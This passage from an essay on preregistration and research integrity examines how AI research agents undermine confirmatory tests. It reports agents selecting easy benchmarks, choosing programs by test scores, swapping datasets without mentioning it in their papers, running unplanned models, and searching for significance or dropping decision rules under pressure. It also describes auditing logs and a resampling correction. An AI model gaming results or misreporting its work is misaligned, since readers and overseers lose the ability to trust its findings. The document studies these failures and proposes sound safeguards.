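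$$z = \frac{z_{\text{pilot}} + z_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and it has to reach 1.96. If the pilot only just passed, with a value of 1.96, the new data need to contribute only 0.81, which happens by chance about 21% of the time. Stronger pilot results need even less help. On average, the false hypothesis passes about 34% of the time.

The same thing can happen to a claim about a whole project. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories. The laboratories had piloted their hypotheses before the confirmatory tests and independent replications. According to a news report quoted in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the paper put replicability at 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. The Center for Open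 Science, whose executive director led one of the laboratories, presented the result as evidence that low replicability is not inevitable.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability had not been the project's original outcome. The researchers had set out to examine whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes its effects decline. They had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although the article said they had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. In the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the editors also raised concerns about misstated hypotheses and incomplete reporting.

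Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes the authors' response: "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They admitted to mistakes, not deceit, and drift could explain what the editors listed, since people who have worked on a project for years can easily misremember which of its questions they registered.

Registering each of the 16 experiments couldn't have protected the main claim from gaming, because that claim was about the whole set. Replicability can be measured by, for example, the share of replications that succeed or how much of the original effect remains, and a researcher who has seen the data knows which measure looks best. Researchers who want to draw a conclusion across several studies therefore need a separate registration for it.

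The Open Science Framework's standard form asks researchers whether they have already collected or looked at the data, as Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues note in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020). The question should help people who would otherwise forget to disclose this, but anyone can answer it falsely. An AI agent's operator can check the answer by logging every time the agent opens a dataset and comparing those times with the time of registration. Data collected after registration give the strongest protection, provided that nobody adds the pilot data to them.

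### Plans loose enough to fit several results

Even a plan filed on time may leave most choices open. For example, Bakker and colleagues note that a plan to use a well-known self-esteem scale doesn't settle which items will count or how the researcher will combine them. To find out how common such gaps are, they drew 106 registrations at random from the Open Science Framework in 2016. Half used a form with little guidance, and half used a structured form with 26 questions. Two coders independently scored how tightly each registration limited 29 choices, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (completely, with an explicit promise not to deviate).

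The structured plans generally scored higher. In a random pair with one plan of each kind, the chance that the structured plan scores higher is 49 percentage points greater than the chance that it scores lower. But both kinds of plan still left some choices open. The coders agreed on how many hypotheses a plan contained in only 14% of cases. If two trained readers can't agree on that number, nobody can tell later whether the author reported every test.

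The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form. Researchers chose which form to use, and the structured one belonged to a competition with 1,000 prizes of $1,000. Staff at the Center for Open Science, where several of the study's authors worked, checked that entries were complete. The prizes and checks should have made the structured plans better, so it is striking that those plans still left so much open.

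Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, surveyed 300 more recent registrations and found everything from brief notes on hypotheses to full protocols. They accept that registering only a hypothesis stops a researcher from changing or misremembering it, but they worry that researchers can then claim the credibility of a confirmatory study while keeping the freedom of an exploratory one. A public prediction may even encourage researchers to design a study to demonstrate the hypothesis instead of testing it.

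One remedy is to have somebody else read the plan before the study starts. Bakker and colleagues did this with their own registration, revising it until a coder who had not helped create the scoring system gave it full marks. A reader could also list the hypotheses and send the list to the author, who would quickly spot any disagreement. An agent can go further and register its analysis as a program. If the program produces one verdict from made-up data without further decisions, the plan is specific enough.

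The choice of test material also needs to be fixed in advance. Vaccaro considers machine-learning benchmarks (standard test problems) less exposed to this kind of search than experiments on AI agents, because standard datasets and measures leave fewer choices. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose them. They invented a puzzle so that the agents could not have seen it in training. In the puzzle, a program has to learn the hidden rule that makes a sequence of coloured shapes acceptable. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, disguised their names, shuffled their order and asked each agent to choose four.

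The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets about evenly from the five difficulty levels when it saw only their names, with 18% of its choices from the easiest level. That share rose to 47% when it also saw the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. This is harmless if the order is random, but not if a developer happens to list the easy datasets first. An operator can prevent both problems by drawing the datasets at random or letting somebody else choose them.

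An agent can also register a specific plan and then do much more than it planned. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two newer agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, planned about 20 statistical models per run but ran 53 on average. Codex, running GPT 5.5, stayed close to its planned number on average, while a sample of 20 human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as they had planned. The extra models may be useful checks, but readers have to correct for the final count in the log, because they will trust the results too much if they correct for 20 tests when there were 53.

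### Many registrations and few reports

A researcher or agent can satisfy every check so far and still mislead readers by testing many claims and reporting only the successes. Suppose an agent registers 50 claims, all false, and tests each one once on fresh data at the 5% level. The expected number that pass, and the chance that at least one passes, are

$$50 \times 0.05 = 2.5 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

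The agent then writes a paper about each success. Each paper has a genuine time-stamp, a specific plan and an untouched test set. A reviewer who compares a paper with its registration will find nothing wrong, and would have to count all 50 registrations to see the problem.

A reader who knows that 50 claims were tested can require a p-value below 0.05/50, or 0.001, which reduces the chance of any false success to about 5%. Repeating each successful test on additional fresh data is less strict. A false claim has a 0.25% chance of passing twice, so the chance that at least one of the 50 passes twice is about 12%.

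The count also helps readers who agree with Rubin that each claim should be judged by itself. Chance alone would produce two or three successes out of 50. Twenty successes would suggest that the agent is good at choosing claims, which would give readers reason to trust its next one more.

For the count to be reliable, the registry has to group entries by whoever controls the agents. Otherwise an operator could spread 50 claims over 50 copies of the same agent, each with a perfect record. It also has to count plans still under embargo, and operators shouldn't be able to remove a failed claim by withdrawing it. The journals' lists of withdrawn Registered Reports follow the same principle, but each covers only one journal.

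An agent doesn't need to intend any of this. Unless each test costs it something, it may simply learn to submit more claims.

### Leaks from the holdout

The fourth weak point concerns the test data. Luo and colleagues looked for two kinds of leak in the same research agents. In the first experiment, they checked whether the agents used test answers while building their programs. They replaced the correct answers with wrong ones for a random 20% or 30% of the test items. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean that the program had also learned the wrong answers or that the agent had tested it on something else.

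The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. The researchers examined the code and found no peeking in any run of either agent. In the high-scoring runs, the agent had replaced the supplied dataset or used only part of it. Planting errors is therefore a useful way to detect a problem even when it doesn't identify the fault, and operators could easily add it to their own tests.

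The second experiment examined how the agents choose which result to develop or report. For each agent, the team collected 20 projects, each with five candidate programs that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. (Validation data are used to compare candidates during development, and test data for one final check.) The team then reversed the test scores, so the best candidate in development had the worst test score. An agent that selected properly would choose the same candidates as before.

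| Agent | Candidate selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in development | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in development | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both agents used the test scores when choosing a program, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the one with the worst development score almost half the time. Choosing a program by its test score makes the test part of development, so the score no longer measures performance on unseen data. This is true even if the agent rejects a program that did well in development and badly on the test because it may have learned quirks of the development data.

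The resulting exaggeration can be modest. If five programs are each truly 70% accurate, make independent errors and are tested on 200 items, the highest score will average about 74%. The exaggeration grows with the number of programs and shrinks with the size of the test.

Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, because the developers had given the selection step access to the test scores. They could fix it by computing those scores only after the agent has committed to one program. If the agent needs feedback before then, they could use a reusable holdout, which limits what each answer reveals. Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, and some of the underlying models are now old. But a newer model wouldn't fix the problem if the selection step could still see the test scores.

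### Gaps in the log

The runs with replaced data also show that a paper can omit what the log records. In one run, Agent Laboratory made its own dataset and wrote in the log that this would allow faster training, but the paper didn't mention the substitution. The AI Scientist v2 made similar substitutions in five runs, and its papers sometimes left them out. The agent may have treated the substitution as an unimportant shortcut, but readers of a paper that omitted it would have thought the scores came from the supplied benchmark.

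Many analysts who work with an AI assistant have no log. The result can be what *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls "invisible forking", in which an analyst tries one specification after another, each in a few seconds, and the assistant neither retains nor reports the earlier ones. Before such tools existed, a search left a trace by default, but now researchers have to make an effort to keep a record of it.

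Luo and colleagues measured how much a log helps an auditor. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four faults: poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of measures and selection of results after the fact. Half of each set contained the fault, which the team inserted by hand where natural examples were scarce. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the fault using either the paper alone or the paper with the log and code.

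| Auditor's material | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, log and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than a coin toss. The log and code helped a great deal, but the auditor still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, most of its alarms would be false:

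$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.78}{0.1 \times 0.78 + 0.9 \times 0.30} \approx 0.22$$

An automated auditor of this quality could flag projects for a person to examine, but it shouldn't decide who gets the reward. A stronger model might do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full log and code with every paper an AI system produces.

The log also has to be complete. Unlike the biologists in Dirnagl's scheme, an agent needn't keep its own log, because the scaffold can write it to a file that the agent can't change. The operator can then check the log against the computing bill. If the log shows ten runs but the bill covers enough computing time for 50, the log is incomplete. An auditor can also rerun a few randomly chosen entries, which takes much less computing than repeating the whole project.

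A complete log may still leave out how hard the agent tried to prove itself wrong. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent had to record how strongly it believed each hypothesis, first when proposing it and again after testing it. Every hypothesis with an initial belief above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or it may have tested those hypotheses too weakly, and the log doesn't show which. An operator could find out by giving some of them to a fresh agent with instructions to refute them.

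### Tentative results under firm headlines

The last weak point is the write-up. Authors can call a study exploratory, and so avoid questions about how many analyses they tried, while claiming a discovery in the title or abstract. Reviewers then apply the lower standard for exploratory work, even though readers will remember the paper as a discovery.

Labels sometimes add to the confusion. Waldron and Allen point out that *Science* has published articles under the heading "hypothesis" with links to preregistrations that had no formal connection to peer review. The heading could mean that the article proposes a hypothesis or that it tests one. The link suggests a test, but no reviewer had approved the plan, as a Registered Report would require. Waldron and Allen recommend reading the original registration, which they say few people do.

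With agents, researchers can check separately whether the estimates and the conclusion change, as Alizadeh and colleagues did in their immigration study. An agent needs a rule to reach a verdict, for instance that the hypothesis counts as supported if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. When the team instructed Claude Code to look for results in favour of the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates barely changed, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed the shift. The agent mostly did this by leaving out the decision rule, not by relaxing it.

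An operator can register the decision rule and have ordinary software apply it, so the agent can't write an abstract with a different verdict. Exploratory work often has no such rule, in which case someone who didn't do the analysis could write the abstract from the full table of results.

What goes into that table also matters. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) had a language model write 480 reports from summaries of invented studies, under different instructions. When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 97% of its reports, compared with none under a neutral instruction. When it was told to search for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 reports were wrong, mostly because they stated too confidently that there was no effect. The summary of a third study clearly marked that an apparent effect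 had failed a robustness check, and none of the 120 reports on that study got the conclusion wrong, whatever the instruction. Another language model graded the reports, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results suggest that failed checks should appear prominently in the material the writer works from.

### Whether coding agents search for significance

These experiments used fairly blunt instructions. In 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether coding agents would p-hack under subtler pressure. They gave two agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and varied the framing of the research and the pressure for a significant result. According to Balani and Panda, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But the agents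 did search through many specifications when a prompt presented this as a way to report uncertainty. They inflated the results more when the study's design left more choices open.

The agents seem to have recognised misconduct more from the wording of the request than from what the task involved, so operators can't treat a refusal as proof that an agent will behave well when the same task is described in respectable language. Operators can limit the damage by leaving agents fewer choices.

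Newer models select results without any such pressure. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst who ran 15 independent tests and reported the best would get a significant result 54% of the time, and one who ran 76 would get one 98% of the time.

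Asking for a compelling finding is asking for a search, so it would be unfair to call the agents' search gaming. The search does harm when a reader treats the resulting p-value as if it came from a single planned test. Some agents tried to prevent this by correcting for the number of analyses, but this failed because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to include. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its reported analysis again when the result was significant.

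It is less clear whether a mere opinion in the prompt has a similar effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given a prior belief, but no instruction to reach a particular result, still produced analyses that diverged in the direction of the belief. Many of the biased reports passed a methodological review. Alizadeh and colleagues found that an anti-immigration opinion changed which methods their agents chose, but not the average estimates or the final verdicts. They used a single, much-studied question, so other data may leave more room for bias.

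Gunsilius and colleagues propose a check that works whether or not the agent intends anything, and doesn't require anyone to know how it searches. After the agent reports an analysis with p-value $p$, the operator draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each. Some samples give a p-value at least as low as the original, and the rest don't. The operator then restarts the agent on samples of both kinds and counts how often it chooses the same analysis. If $a_1$ is that share for the favourable samples and $a_0$ is the share for the others, the corrected value is

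$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

Suppose an agent reports $p = 0.03$ and, when rerun, chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often on both kinds of sample, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

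The method assumes, among other things, that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and that it selects results in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. An operator may not be able to verify these assumptions. The method also treats the prompt as fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where a person reads the results and then rewrites the prompt. The agent also has to choose the same analysis often enough for the operator to count. It may do so when the question is well defined, but an agent told to find something interesting could choose a different analysis on almost every attempt. For an open-ended search, the operator may still need to test the finding on data the agent has never had access to.
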